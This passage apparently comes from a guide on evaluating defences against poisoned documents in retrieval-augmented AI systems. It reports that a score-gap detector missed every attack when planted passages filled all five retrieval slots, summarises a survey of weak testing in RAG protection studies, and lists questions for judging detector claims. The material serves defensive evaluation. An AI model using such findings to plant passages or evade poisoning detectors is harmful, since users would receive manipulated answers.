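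Changing the number of planted passages can reverse a detector's test result. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector that looks for an unusual gap in the retrieval scores, with a threshold set for 1% false alarms. It caught 59 of 60 successful attacks when each question had one planted passage, and none of 96 when each had five. In the second test, planted passages filled all five retrieval slots, so they had no genuine passages to stand out from.

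### Judging someone else's test

*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 118 studies of RAG protection by what they measured. The largest group, 47 studies, measured whether a system resisted manipulation or credited the right source. A recurrence detector belongs in this group. Of the 118 studies, 61 used attack success or similar measures, but a low success rate can mean anything from a blocked injection to a failed attempt to extract personal data.

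In the survey, 92% of the studies reported improved protection, which Liu and colleagues attribute largely to easy tests. Only 11 studies let the attacker learn from several queries, while 51 allowed a single query. Researchers almost always tested their own defences, and 61% of the studies did not report confidence intervals or another adequate measure of uncertainty. Studies of poisoning and injection did better than most on adaptive attackers, and about half of them got a good rating.

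A buyer or reader can use these questions to judge a claim that a method detects poisoned documents by provenance:

1. Where did the source labels come from? In Kumar and Sahaym's test, the labels identified every planted document, so they refused to count any result that used the labels as detection.
2. Did the test follow time order, with a threshold fixed in advance?
3. Did the session labels contain a real detector's errors, including errors that repeat on the same document?
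4. What were the miss rate and false-alarm rate at that threshold, and how many good documents would it withhold each month in a corpus of your size?
5. How many sessions did each attack reach before quarantine, including attacks that the detector never found?
6. How many texts did the testers plant per question and in total, and could a detector spot them by their length or a copied question?
7. Did an attacker who knew the method try to hide a planted document, and try to frame a good one?
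8. How many users got correct answers with the defence on, both under attack and in normal use?
9. Who ran the test, and how wide are the confidence intervals?
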